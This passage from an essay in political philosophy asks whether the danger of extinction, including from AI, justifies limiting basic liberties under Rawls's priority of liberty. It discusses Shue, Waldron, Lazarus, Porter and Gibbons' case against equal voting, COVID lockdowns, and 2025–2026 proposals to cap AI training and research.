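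That answer shows that hunger weakens the guarantee, but not that hunger removes it. Yonehara (2021), in *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?*, notes that some critics deny that any right is basic in Shue's sense, and that Pogge has offered a counterexample. Ordinary experience gives the critics some support, since people in violent cities do vote, publish newspapers and go to church, at some risk to themselves. Shue claimed only that nobody can "fully" enjoy a right under a credible threat. This is plausible, but it makes security a matter of degree. A government then has to decide how much security is worth how much liberty, and it cannot work that out from the claim that security is necessary.

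A risk of extinction raises a further problem, because it need not hinder anyone from exercising their rights in the meantime. A gang outside the church affects whether a worshipper dares to go in today, but a small chance that AI will kill her in twenty years doesn't affect what she dares to do now unless she believes the risk is real.

Herington (2019), in *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*, imagines three women who have their hearts examined at thirty. One learns that she has a defect with a 30 percent chance of killing her in any year. Another has the same defect, but the laboratory mixes up the results and tells her that she is healthy. The third is healthy. All three lead outwardly identical lives and die in a car accident at forty, although the two with the defect had less than a 3 percent chance of surviving that long. Herington argues that the risk made life worse only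 for the woman who knew about it, because it affected her feelings and what she could reasonably plan. If he is right, an AI risk that people have never heard of does not make their lives worse unless the disaster happens.

Herington grants, however, that anyone choosing beforehand has a strong reason to prefer the healthy woman's life. Legislators also choose beforehand, so the risk matters to them even if it has not yet harmed anyone. Shue could add that people can lack a guarantee before anything goes wrong, as did the woman who walked to church unharmed.

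Woodward (2002), in *Shue on Basic Rights*, accepts much of Shue's argument but objects that it implies a right to a world government and a duty to establish one. He thinks the coercive power such a government would need would undermine other rights that follow from the same argument, so nobody could guarantee all of them together. The danger from AI makes this objection stronger. If a system built in one country could kill people in every other, no state can guarantee its own citizens' safety by itself, and a global authority able to inspect every large computer would hold enormous power. States could share the work by treaty, which would concentrate less power but require each of them to trust the others' enforcement.

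### Waldron on what security is and whose security counts

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron noticed that people who talk about trading liberty for security rarely explain what they mean by security. The simplest view, which Waldron calls the pure safety conception in *Safety and Security* (2012), is that a person becomes more secure as her probability of death or injury falls. He keeps physical safety at the core of the idea but thinks people want more than that. Someone who had to spend much of her time hiding in a sealed room might be safe from attack, but she would have lost the career and family life she wanted safety for. People also want freedom from fear, and some assurance that their safety will last, because nobody can make long-term plans if they have survived only by luck. Waldron finds this last point in Jeremy Bentham, who thought that expectation joins the separate moments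 of a life into a whole.

On this richer view, a serious risk can already be a loss. A couple who believe that AI may kill everyone within twenty years have lost some of their assurance, and may decide not to have children. This strengthens the case for restrictions under Rawls's 1982 wording, since a person who cannot rely on the future can hardly plan a complete life. But the restrictions may also reduce people's security. Waldron counts legal routines, such as search warrants and an early hearing for anyone arrested, among the things people rely on. A government that abandons these routines in an emergency disrupts the way of life it wants to protect.

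Waldron's account gives governments too much latitude by treating fear as part of insecurity. He acknowledges that when the public is much more afraid than the facts justify, officials may seem condescending if they ignore the fear but may harm other people if they act on it. He asks what should happen if only locking up all the young Muslim men in the cities would calm everyone else. Wolfendale, in *Moral Security* (2017), answers that actual safety should come first, and that fear justifies at most some effort to bring people's beliefs closer to the facts. She points out that governments have defended indefinite detention, mass surveillance and torture by describing terrorism as an existential threat, when the risk to most people is small.

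She also reports what the philosophers Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson call precautionary excess. For example, a man who sees his neighbour putting bars on the windows puts up bars too, although burglary has not increased. Governments could copy one another's emergency powers over AI in the same way, each taking the others' alarm as evidence of danger.

Waldron also asks whose security a government is protecting. If police shoot suspected terrorists on sight, most people may be safer, while people who resemble the suspects are in more danger than before. He suggests laying out how liberty and security are each spread across different groups, and then asking how a measure would change both. For an imaginary law that puts AI researchers under surveillance, the result might look like this:

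| Group | Change in liberty | Change in security |
|---|---|---|
| Most citizens | Almost none | Lower risk of extinction |
| AI researchers | Officials read their messages and approve their papers | Lower risk of extinction, some risk of wrongful prosecution |
| Researchers born in a rival country | The same, and some lose their jobs | Lower risk of extinction, higher risk of wrongful prosecution |

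Economists often call security a public good, meaning that nobody can keep others from benefiting and that one person's benefit takes nothing from another's. Waldron doubts that security against terrorism fits this description, since attackers threaten some places more than others, officials protect some people better than others, and the protective measures may themselves endanger people. Preventing extinction comes much closer to being a public good, because a government cannot save one citizen while leaving out her neighbour. The burdens of prevention can still be as uneven as those in the table.

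Rawls's test for unequal liberty requires that the researchers be able to accept the law, and a researcher born abroad may reasonably ask why it should burden her more than a colleague who does the same work.

### How much a precondition justifies

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, some people argued that citizens should be a little braver and accept more danger to keep their rights. Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, uses Shue's argument to ask whether this position makes sense. If rights are worth nothing without security, someone who accepts more danger for the sake of her rights is mistaken.

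Waldron denies in his 2012 chapter that security must therefore have absolute priority. Someone who wants security only for the sake of rights would be perverse to devote everything to security and nothing to the rights. To illustrate, let *s* be the chance that people survive to use their rights, and *e* the share of their present rights that they still have if they survive. The share of their present rights they can expect to enjoy is then *s* × *e*.

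| Policy | *s* | *e* | *s* × *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.950 |
| Ban on publishing a few dangerous results | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.960 |
| Permanent surveillance of everyone | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.495 |

A government that gave security absolute priority would choose surveillance, which has the highest *s*. One that wanted security for the sake of rights would choose the narrow ban. (Hart's difficulty about measuring liberty applies to *e* here, although it would take a very unusual scale to make the last row the best.)

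Waldron adds that a necessary condition is worth meeting only if the other conditions can be met too. He would have to begin astronaut training now to visit the moon, but he has no reason to begin, since he is not going. Suppose a country bans a line of AI research that its rivals will certainly continue, and that the danger is the same wherever the research takes place. The ban may be necessary for survival, but it restricts liberty without making anyone safer. Supporters of the ban have to show that the rivals would probably stop too, or that stopping at home would reduce the danger by itself.

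He also warns against treating safety only as a means to rights, because people fight to stay alive long after they have lost any hope of a free or enjoyable life. Valuing survival for its own sake seems the most natural reason for wanting to prevent extinction, but it cannot count under Rawls's rule.

### Fredman, Powell and security from want

Two legal scholars, Sandra Fredman and Rhonda Powell, take security to cover much more than protection from attack. Both build on the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges people's lives by what they are able to do and be. Lazarus reports that Fredman defends a right to security from want, as a means to the full exercise of autonomy. In *Rights as Security* (2019), Powell argues that nobody can understand "security" without knowing what is to be secure and against what. The word is so flexible that governments can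 easily use it to support repression, so she ties the right to what people need to live as persons. She proposes seeing human rights law as a whole as a means to this end. She accepts that any legal right to security needs artificial boundaries, because otherwise it would overrun the other rights.

Either view easily covers extinction, since the dead cannot do anything. Powell's idea of personhood is also close to Rawls's two moral powers, and her questions help in judging a law. A minister who proposes an AI security bill should be able to say whether it protects citizens' lives, the constitution or a company's trade secrets, and against whom.

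The difficulty comes from what else these rights include. If people have a right to security from want, a government could argue that faster AI development protects security by making food and medicine cheaper. The same right would then support both banning dangerous systems and building them. Fredman's right allows such decisions to count some of the economic gains that Rawls's ranking excluded. It might cover only a minimum, but a great many people still lack that minimum.

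Turner, in *A ‘Positive’, ‘Communitarian’ Right to Security in the Age of ‘Super-Terrorism’* (2017), focuses on violence but argues that the right to security is collective. He draws on European human rights law, which requires states to protect life from private attackers, and gives security more weight against liberty. On this view, a government that showed a real danger of extinction could easily justify restrictions, because the whole community's existence would be at stake. But a collective right makes it easier to argue that the community's gain outweighs what a few people lose, and Rawls did not accept that argument as a justification for less liberty.

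### Lazarus's case for a narrow right

In *The Right to Security* (2015), Lazarus argues against the idea that security is a "meta-right", a right on which all the others rest, and defends a specific, narrow right instead. Her 2025 article restates Shue's claim as a duty on the state to reduce the risk of future threats, including those that reasonably make people afraid, until everyone can enjoy their other rights. She raises five objections to a right of this kind.

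Her strongest objection, at least for AI, is that the right has no definite content, because it depends on risk forecasts that often escape proper scrutiny and are easy for politicians to exploit. Forecasts of extinction are harder to check than most. She also argues that a right to the conditions of all other rights largely duplicates them, and that nothing limits its reach, since security is, in Waldron's phrase, a voracious ideal. She fears that the rights security is supposed to serve will therefore end up subordinate to it.

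Her remaining objection is less convincing. She says basic rights should rest on values such as liberty, equality and dignity, whereas Shue offers only the fact that people need security to use their rights. But people who value all their rights have a reason to value whatever all those rights require. Rawls reasoned similarly when he called the integrity of the person a supporting liberty.

Plenty of evidence supports Lazarus's claim that politicians abuse the idea. Under emergency laws in El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele has imprisoned 83,000 people, mostly gang members who have not yet had a trial, and the murder rate has fallen sharply. He told the United Nations in 2024 that he had in fact freed millions. In France, the slogan that security is the first of the liberties spread from the far right under Jean-Marie Le Pen to a conservative president and then to a centre-left prime minister.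 Human rights campaigners have used similar reasoning. William Schulz, then head of Amnesty International in the United States, said after the 2001 attacks that some would call security the most important right, because the dead can hardly exercise any other.

Bukele's claim that he jailed thousands to free millions has the same form as Rawls's rule. Rawls would have asked him to justify the policy to the prisoners, including any innocent man still waiting for a trial. That is hard to do, but a politician can easily claim to restrict liberty for the sake of liberty without trying to do it.

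In Lazarus's narrow version, security is one right among many, and a government must weigh it proportionately against the others. It may even be only part of the right to life. The United Nations Human Rights Committee gave the right a similar scope in 2014, when it held that states must protect people from foreseeable threats to their lives or bodily integrity, whoever makes them, but that the right does not cover every risk to health. Lazarus stresses that such duties have a "coercive sting", because a state that must protect possible victims must also coerce possible attackers. Courts therefore have to consider the rights of both.

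Her model is a German case from 2006. After the 2001 attacks, Germany passed a law allowing the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked aircraft that its hijackers meant to use as a weapon, even with innocent passengers aboard. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down. It accepted that the state has a duty to protect the people on the ground and wide discretion over how to do so, but held that the state may use only means the constitution permits.

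This supplies the limit on means that Rawls's rule lacked in the example of the tortured suspect. The German court did not ask whether more people would die on the ground than in the plane. On the same principle, a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe would not give the state any powers that the constitution denies it. But the court left open whether its answer would change for attacks aimed at destroying the state and its legal order, which extinction would also destroy.

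When the threat is extinction, Lazarus's limit on means matters more than her requirement of proportion. Almost any restriction will look proportionate when weighed against everyone's death, so if proportion were the only limit, a narrow right to security would justify nearly as much as the broad one. Lazarus allows governments to do less than the other theorists do mainly because she requires specific duties and lawful means. But a constitution written without extinction in mind may forbid a measure that is needed. She could fairly reply that a country in that position should amend its constitution openly rather than let officials make the exception themselves.

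### Whether an unprecedented catastrophe is a standard threat

Shue required guarantees only against standard threats, so his argument supports AI restrictions only if an AI catastrophe is a standard threat. He described threats to physical security as among the most serious and, in much of the world, the most widespread hindrances to enjoying any right. Waldron, in his 2009 chapter, holds that anyone interested in rights must be ready to deal with the threats of violence and lack of subsistence. If "standard" means common, extinction caused by AI is not a standard threat, because it has never happened.

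But Shue limited the guarantee to effective defences against threats that people can predict and do something about, because no society can protect people against every imaginable danger. A new threat can meet that description. Hardly anyone's rights had suffered from nuclear weapons in 1950, but a government that ignored the weapons would have failed its citizens. Shue has since written about climate change as a matter of human rights, and he subtitled a 2015 essay "Future Human Rights Generate Urgent Present Duties". The Human Rights Committee, in its 2019 comment on the right to life, likewise asks states to guard against reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies, regardless of how often they have occurred.

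Wolfendale quotes a definition by the philosopher Stephen John that goes further: a person is completely secure only if she believes, truly and with good grounds, that she will continue to function normally across the range of plausible futures. If a future in which AI kills everyone is plausible, nobody is completely secure now. But the definition doesn't help much with the disagreement about AI, because the two sides disagree about which futures are plausible.

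The question is easier if we separate the ways a catastrophe might happen. If someone uses an AI system to design a weapon and kills millions, that is a standard threat, because it is murder, which comes first on Shue's list, even though the method is new. If rulers use AI to make their power permanent, that is also a standard threat, because many governments have attempted the same thing with older tools.

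A system that escapes its makers' control and kills everyone is a different case, because it counts as a standard threat only so far as the evidence makes it predictable. Experts disagree about how predictable it is, which is a problem for Shue's theory as well as for Rawls's test of evidence.

The misuse of emergency powers, on the other hand, is a standard threat under any reading of the term. Shue named governments among those who can use violence to stop people from exercising their rights, and the arrests in El Salvador are a recent example. If a country lets officials search private computers to prevent an AI catastrophe, it has to guarantee its citizens protection from those officials too, through courts, elections and limits on how long the powers last. Shue's theory makes these safeguards part of security itself, because citizens who can't remove the officials who protect them may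 be safe but don't have a right to safety.

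## The 2024 argument that existential risk counts against equal political liberty

From the spring of 2020, governments closed workplaces, banned gatherings and ordered people to stay at home to slow the spread of COVID-19. These lockdowns restricted freedom of assembly, one of Rawls's basic liberties, to save lives. Philosophers therefore had to ask of a real policy whether saving lives can count as protecting liberty. In 2024, the philosophers Porter and Gibbons asked whether the danger of extinction gives people a reason to give up the equal right to vote, which lockdowns had mostly left alone.

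### Lockdowns and liberty

Oberman (2022), in *Freedom and Viruses*, defends lockdowns in the name of freedom, using a narrow view that counts only obstacles imposed by other people. He argues that death at other people's hands is the severest loss of freedom, because a prisoner can still do a few things but a dead person can do nothing. Bertram (2020) made the similar point in *Freedom, lockdown, and COVID-19* that freedom is worth nothing to the dead. Oberman counts infections as obstacles imposed by other people because people pass them on, usually knowing that they might. A lockdown can therefore leave a population with more freedom overall. It can also shift freedom towards those who have least, such as an old man who cannot reach the supermarket without walking through a crowd.

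Oberman also answers the objection that the dead cannot be unfree because they no longer exist. A man locked in a building is unfree to leave even if he believes the door is open, so people can lose freedom without experiencing the loss. This removes the most obvious reason for thinking that only the living can be unfree. In another of his examples, a tyrant builds walls to control wildlife and accidentally imprisons her people. She restricts their freedom without intending to, and by the same reasoning, so would a company whose AI system escaped and killed people.

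Oberman measures freedom by the actions people can perform, while Rawls gave no priority to freedom as such. To fit Rawls's rule, the argument needs the further premise that death also removes the basic liberties.

On the other side, *Civil Liberties in a Lockdown*, a draft paper on COVID-19, points out that liberals usually put civil liberties ahead of saving lives, and gives Rawls as the leading example. For example, liberal states let a Jehovah's Witness refuse a blood transfusion that would save her, let an irreplaceable heart surgeon retire early, and do not impose quarantines every winter, though flu kills tens of thousands of people a year. The draft allows an exception for disasters if the restrictions are short, serve only public health, prevent much more harm than they cause, and are no heavier than necessary. It finds all four conditions doubtful for COVID-19. To show that emergency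 restrictions can last, it notes that the Obama and Trump administrations used the Espionage Act of 1917, a wartime law against spying, to prosecute suspected leakers.

Most of these examples do little to weaken a liberty-based defence of lockdowns. An infected man in a crowded bar may kill someone, whereas the Witness endangers only herself and the surgeon merely stops helping. Flu is the only close parallel, and it threatens far fewer people. Rawls could not use the harm condition as it stands, because it compares quantities of welfare. The duration condition fits his rule much better, since a restriction that never ends is a permanent loss of liberty.

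White, van Basshuysen and Frisch (2021), in *When is Lockdown Justified?*, argue that the British government had sufficient grounds for its first lockdown, even though it relied on epidemiological models that little data could check. Rainey and Giubilini, in *Return to Status Quo Ante*, also accept lockdown as a way to protect liberty, but insist that emergency measures be reversible. Giubilini (2023), in *Freedom, diseases, and public health restrictions*, is more sceptical that public health and freedom do not conflict. People care whether an option has become risky or impossible, and whether someone limited it deliberately. A law against publishing AI research deliberately closes an option today, whereas the danger of catastrophe makes every option a little less secure. A citizen might reasonably mind the law more, at least while the danger is small.

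People could judge lockdowns afterwards by counting deaths and checking whether the rules had ended. Porter and Gibbons base their argument on the fact that nobody will be able to do this after a failed defence against extinction.

### Why the parties might doubt democracy

They define an existential risk as the risk of a catastrophe that would permanently destroy humanity's ability to develop and exercise the two moral powers. This adapts the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which refers to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Their definition covers asteroid strikes, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and a worldwide tyranny from which nobody could recover. It suits Rawls's theory better than Ord's does, because the loss it describes is one that the parties in the original position already care about.

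The parties do not know which generation they belong to, and they must choose principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Rawls used this requirement mainly to work out how much each generation should save for the next. He mentioned natural resources and genetic policy in passing and never discussed extinction. Porter and Gibbons argue that no generation would want its predecessors to have followed principles that endangered its existence. They add that the basic-needs principle, which Rawls ranked before the liberties, supports the same conclusion. They also cite Ord's estimate that the total existential risk over the next century is about 1 in 6. They think that even if the true figure were ten times smaller, no generation would accept principles that weakened its defences.

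The argument's appeal to a generation's own safety is more secure than its appeal to future generations. The parties know that their generation exists, so they know that no earlier risk ended in extinction, and people who are never born have no representative among them. Porter and Gibbons reply that duties to the future come from the idea of society as fair cooperation over time, not from the claims of particular future people. They hardly need this reply, because a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people alive now.

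Behind the veil of ignorance, the parties may use general facts only if they are well established. Porter and Gibbons think the dangers of asteroids, nuclear war and engineered pandemics qualify, but they list misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, among the dangers whose status people still dispute. So their argument does not rest on AI, and the parties could not reason from an AI catastrophe in particular when choosing principles. A legislature could, because it knows more about its own time.

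Because no one can wait for extinction to learn which governments prevent it, Porter and Gibbons ask how well political systems make informed, rational and far-sighted decisions in general. They find three weaknesses in democracy, which they define as any system with equal and universal suffrage.

One problem is voter ignorance. Learning enough to vote well takes a lot of time, and a single vote almost never changes a result, so it makes sense for most people not to bother. Many voters don't know basic facts about their institutions or the candidates, let alone the computer science and decision theory needed to understand the risk from AI. Politicians still have to respond to what those voters want.

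Voter irrationality has a similar cause. A mistaken political belief does almost no harm to the person who holds it, while she may lose friends by adopting a more moderate one.

They think the most important weakness may be short-termism. People everywhere neglect distant dangers, but elections make the neglect worse. If a politician spends public money to prevent a pandemic thirty years from now, voters pay for it without seeing any result, and many of those who would benefit cannot vote yet. Many politicians also depend on organisations that want quick results.

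Porter and Gibbons compare the parties to a man who must bet on several horse races before he has seen all the horses. A colt limps past with three legs in casts. The man has reason to doubt that this colt will win every race, even though he does not know whether the other horses are healthier.

Some defenders of democracy reply that a group can judge well even when its members individually do not, citing Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority voting. If 1,001 people vote independently and each is right 51 percent of the time, the majority is right about 74 percent of the time, and with 100,001 voters it is almost always right. But if each voter is right only 49 percent of the time, the majority is wrong equally often. Porter and Gibbons think voters probably fall below one half on many important questions, and that the right answer about existential risk is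 seldom on the ballot. They accept that today's democracies are richer than today's dictatorships and less prone to famine, but say that many scholars credit this to liberal institutions rather than to elections. They add that they are not proposing dictatorship.

### Political experimentalism

Porter and Gibbons propose political experimentalism, the view that a just society may try out some non-democratic systems to see which serve its aims best. They suggest epistocracy, which gives more power to better-informed citizens, and lottocracy, in which citizens chosen by lot hold office. A society could also try mixtures of systems, or systems nobody has thought of yet. Every candidate would have to respect liberty of conscience, fair equality of opportunity and all the other requirements of Rawls's two principles. Porter and Gibbons note that Rawls left the choice between private ownership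 and socialism to each country's circumstances, and they ask why the choice of political system should be different.

Porter and Gibbons claim that their proposal can meet Rawls's condition for unequal liberty, because people with less political liberty might gain better protection for their other liberties. A woman whose vote counts for less than her neighbour's might be more likely to stay alive and keep her freedom of speech and conscience. They quote Rawls's description of political liberty as "subordinate to the other freedoms". They also think the arrangement would not insult her, since judges who can strike down laws have a power that other citizens lack, and this does not imply that the others are inferior.

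They do not know which system would reduce the risk most, and they don't claim to know that it isn't democracy. They present their reasons for dropping the requirement as significant but possibly not decisive. They also leave aside the argument they regard as Rawls's most important for equal political liberty, that citizens need it for their self-respect. In a footnote, they say they think such arguments fail but leave refuting them for another occasion.

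Someone might object that because the risk of extinction never goes away, no society enjoys the reasonably favorable conditions under which the priority of liberty holds. Rawls's principles would then not apply, and that risk would give no reason to revise them. Porter and Gibbons reply that Rawls knew about nuclear weapons and still believed that the United States of his day enjoyed such conditions. If he had denied that it did, his theory would have applied to no actual democracy.

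Porter and Gibbons also consider leaving the problem to the people who write the constitution, who could protect the future with the limits on majorities that Rawls allowed. They answer that these people must follow the principles already chosen, and so can consider only a narrow range of systems. They add that existing democracies have very different constitutions, and most do next to nothing about existential risk. This answer is weaker than the one about favorable conditions, because neglect by most democracies does not show that a democracy which designed its institutions to address the problem would fail.

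Their discussion of particular reforms has a similar gap. They examine six reforms, including an official who speaks for future generations and extra voting weight for the young. They think that legislative chambers chosen by lot or charged with representing future generations would counter ignorance and irrationality best, but object that such chambers might do worse than ones that screened out the least informed. They also object that these chambers would have mostly advisory powers, but a constitution can give a chamber real powers.

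A lottery also need not make liberty unequal. If every adult has the same chance of a seat, everyone gives up the same amount of electoral control, and there is no group with fewer rights that would have to consent to the change. The unequal vote is therefore the part of the proposal that most needs the revision of Rawls's principles.

### Whether a system that might be safer is enough

In March 2026, Lingnan University's record of Porter and Gibbons' article listed two Scopus citations, so there seems to be little published discussion of it yet. The article's main difficulty is that Rawls's rule allows a loss of liberty only if it protects people's other liberties, and Porter and Gibbons show only that some other system might protect them.

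They could reply that they take away nobody's vote. They only deny that justice always requires equal voting, and each experiment would still need its own justification. That is true, but a government that wanted to run such an experiment would have to offer the citizens who lost political power more than a possibility of greater safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that a democracy faces a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and that the chance under some untried system is equally likely to be 3 percent or 7 percent. The average is still 5 percent, so citizens who accept the change give up political power and on average gain no safety.

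The experiment could be valuable if it showed which figure was right and the country could then go back. Half the time the country would keep the system with a 3 percent risk, and half the time it would return to 5 percent, so the average risk would fall to 4 percent. But a country would learn very little about a risk of a few percent from surviving a twenty-year trial, so it would have to judge by indirect signs, such as how much the government spent on preventing pandemics.

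Going back may be harder still, because citizens who have lost the vote depend on their rulers to return it. *One Person, at Least One Vote?*, an essay on political equality that discusses Rawls, considers a view on which giving some people extra votes is not unjust in itself, and treats concern about abuse as a concession to likely misbehaviour. Porter and Gibbons cannot treat abuse as a side issue, because by their own definition a permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe. An experiment that ended in one would have caused what it was meant to prevent. They say that a full account would have to settle how long experiments last and what counts as success, but they do not attempt one.

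Porter and Gibbons also hold democracy to a stricter standard than Rawls does. They ask whether it "always minimizes" existential risk, but nobody can be sure that any system does. Rawls's revised first principle requires only a fully adequate scheme of liberties. A defender of equal voting could accept that an epistocracy might be slightly safer and ask whether democracy keeps the danger low enough for people to live complete lives. If it doesn't, the case for change is serious, but Porter and Gibbons would need to argue that it doesn't.

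The same form of argument also applies to the liberties that Porter and Gibbons want to keep. It is doubtful whether freedom of speech always minimizes existential risk, because someone may publish the design of a weapon, or whether freedom of association does, because dangerous groups use it. Porter and Gibbons acknowledge that the parties may have reason to reject other requirements that turn out to hinder the prevention of existential catastrophes. Opponents of censorship should find that alarming. If a mere possibility of greater safety counts against one basic liberty, it counts against all of them, and the priority of liberty no longer serves the purpose for which Rawls introduced it.

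Rawls's phrase about political liberty being subordinate also gives the argument little support, because he made it conditional. He was discussing John Stuart Mill's proposal to give extra votes to better-educated people, and compared the state to a ship whose passengers let the captain steer. To the extent that the comparison holds, he wrote, political liberty ranks below the freedoms that the voyage serves. He added that self-government has other grounds, including its effect on citizens' self-esteem. So he answered the argument for unequal votes partly with the kind of consideration that Porter and Gibbons leave for another occasion.

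An epistocracy would also have to identify the people who know best. *Civil Liberties in a Lockdown* cites evidence that people tend to recognise someone as an expert when he shares their politics. A rule that gave more votes to those who understood AI would probably give many of them to employees of the companies that build it.

The argument still supports a more modest claim. Elections give politicians little incentive to prevent distant disasters, and a country that takes existential risk seriously should correct for this. It can give an agency's leaders long terms and a legal duty to consider the future, or let a chamber chosen by lot delay certain laws. Rawls's rule already permits such measures when they protect everyone's liberties, so the parties don't have to abandon equal voting to get them.

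### Climate change and failing governments

Porter and Gibbons work within what Rawls called ideal theory, which asks what principles should govern a society where nearly everyone acts justly. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, argues that this starting point can hide the danger of extinction altogether. Climate activists often speak of extinction, but philosophers who write about climate justice seldom do. McLaughlin thinks this is because these philosophers assume that states will keep warming below some acceptable limit, and so never consider extreme warming. Since states persistently fail to do their share, he thinks the assumption should be reconsidered.

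He defines existential risk more narrowly than Porter and Gibbons do, as a threat of human extinction, and builds in no view about why extinction would be bad. He has little sympathy for longtermism, the view that making the far future go well is a key moral priority, and he notes that many indigenous peoples have already suffered the destruction of their own communities. He does not claim that climate change is likely to end humanity, but he questions the confidence of writers such as Ord, who finds it difficult to see how even 13°C of warming could end humanity directly. Warming could also act indirectly, by causing wars, spreading disease and straining social systems until several collapse together.

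McLaughlin outlines three ways to connect extinction with justice. Two use extinction to say more exactly what is wrong with climate change. In the third, which he finds most promising, the worst possible outcomes affect what people may do to resist climate injustice. Rawls discussed the related question of when citizens may break the law to protest serious injustice.

Porter and Gibbons use the danger of catastrophe to loosen a limit on how governments may distribute power, while McLaughlin suggests that it could widen what citizens may do when their governments fail them. Which response makes more sense depends partly on who is to blame. If ignorant voters are the main reason that states neglect a danger, reducing their influence might help. But McLaughlin cites the philosopher Henry Shue, who blames oil and gas executives and corrupt politicians for three wasted decades on climate change.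 Porter and Gibbons also mention in a footnote that powerful interests often capture elected officials. Where that is the main cause, taking power from voters removes one of the few checks on those interests. People in an experimentalist state could still protest against a reckless AI company, because they would keep their freedom of speech and assembly, but some or all of them would have less power to remove officials who ignored them.

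## Restrictions proposed against an AI catastrophe in 2025 and 2026, tested by the rule

Porter and Gibbons asked whether the danger of extinction could justify taking political power from some voters. The best-known recent proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe would leave everyone's vote alone and instead limit computer chips, research or the release of new systems. Rawls's rule protects only the basic liberties, so it treats these limits very differently from one another. It might not apply to a law that cost an AI company billions of dollars, but it might forbid one that stopped a dozen mathematicians from publishing.

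### From a one-sentence statement to draft laws

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people at essentially all cognitive tasks until scientists broadly agree that companies can do so safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* lists the loss of freedoms and civil liberties among the reasons for the ban, along with human extinction. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that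 the organisers' own polling found 64 percent agreement and 5 percent support for the status quo.

A month later, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The coalition would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using it, but nobody could train another model on that scale.

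To make cheating difficult, the coalition would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Since better algorithms can improve AI without more chips, the coalition would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a more cautious letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories want to be able to slow development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan,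 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly, without halting training, so that work on safety can keep up. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he added an outline for American legislation but still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI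 first.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes a proposed law that would require companies to assess the risks before each training run. A regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more powerful new model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend this period. The law would also forbid companies to train or deploy models above certain capability levels without appropriate safeguards.

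On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI would raise the limits as safety methods improve, but UA.News notes that it did not explain the government's role or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further, with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports.

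### Which liberties the measures touch

| Measure | Proposed by | Basic liberty affected |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on large training runs and on chips | Scher and colleagues | Usually none |
| Testing, waiting periods and bans on release | Amodei | Usually none |
| Bans on research and on publishing it | Scher and colleagues | Freedom of thought and speech |
| Searches for hidden chips | Scher and colleagues | Protection against arbitrary seizure, if officials search homes |
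| A small council that can change the limits | Scher and colleagues | Political liberty |

Rawls's list of basic liberties leaves out the ownership of productive assets, so a company has no basic liberty to own 100,000 chips, to train a model of any size or to sell it before anyone has tested it. The government can limit these things for an ordinary reason such as saving lives, without showing that a disaster is nearly certain.

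Ordinary reasons count on both sides, however. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a cap on training delays such cures, people will die who would otherwise have lived. Under Rawls's rule, a legislature has no ground for ignoring those deaths, because the cap is an economic regulation with benefits and harms, and does not protect one basic liberty at the expense of another. A legislature may reasonably reject the cap if the harms are too great.

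A badly drawn cap could also be unfair. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, accuses Anthropic of lobbying for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to burden its smaller competitors. OhmyNews, in *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, reports his complaint that a start-up adapting a freely available model of that size would presumably inherit every duty of a giant company, although the leading models take about 10²⁷. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), uses a threshold of 10²⁶. In Rawls's theory, Sacks's complaint concerns fair equality of opportunity rather than a basic liberty. It is a good reason to raise the threshold.

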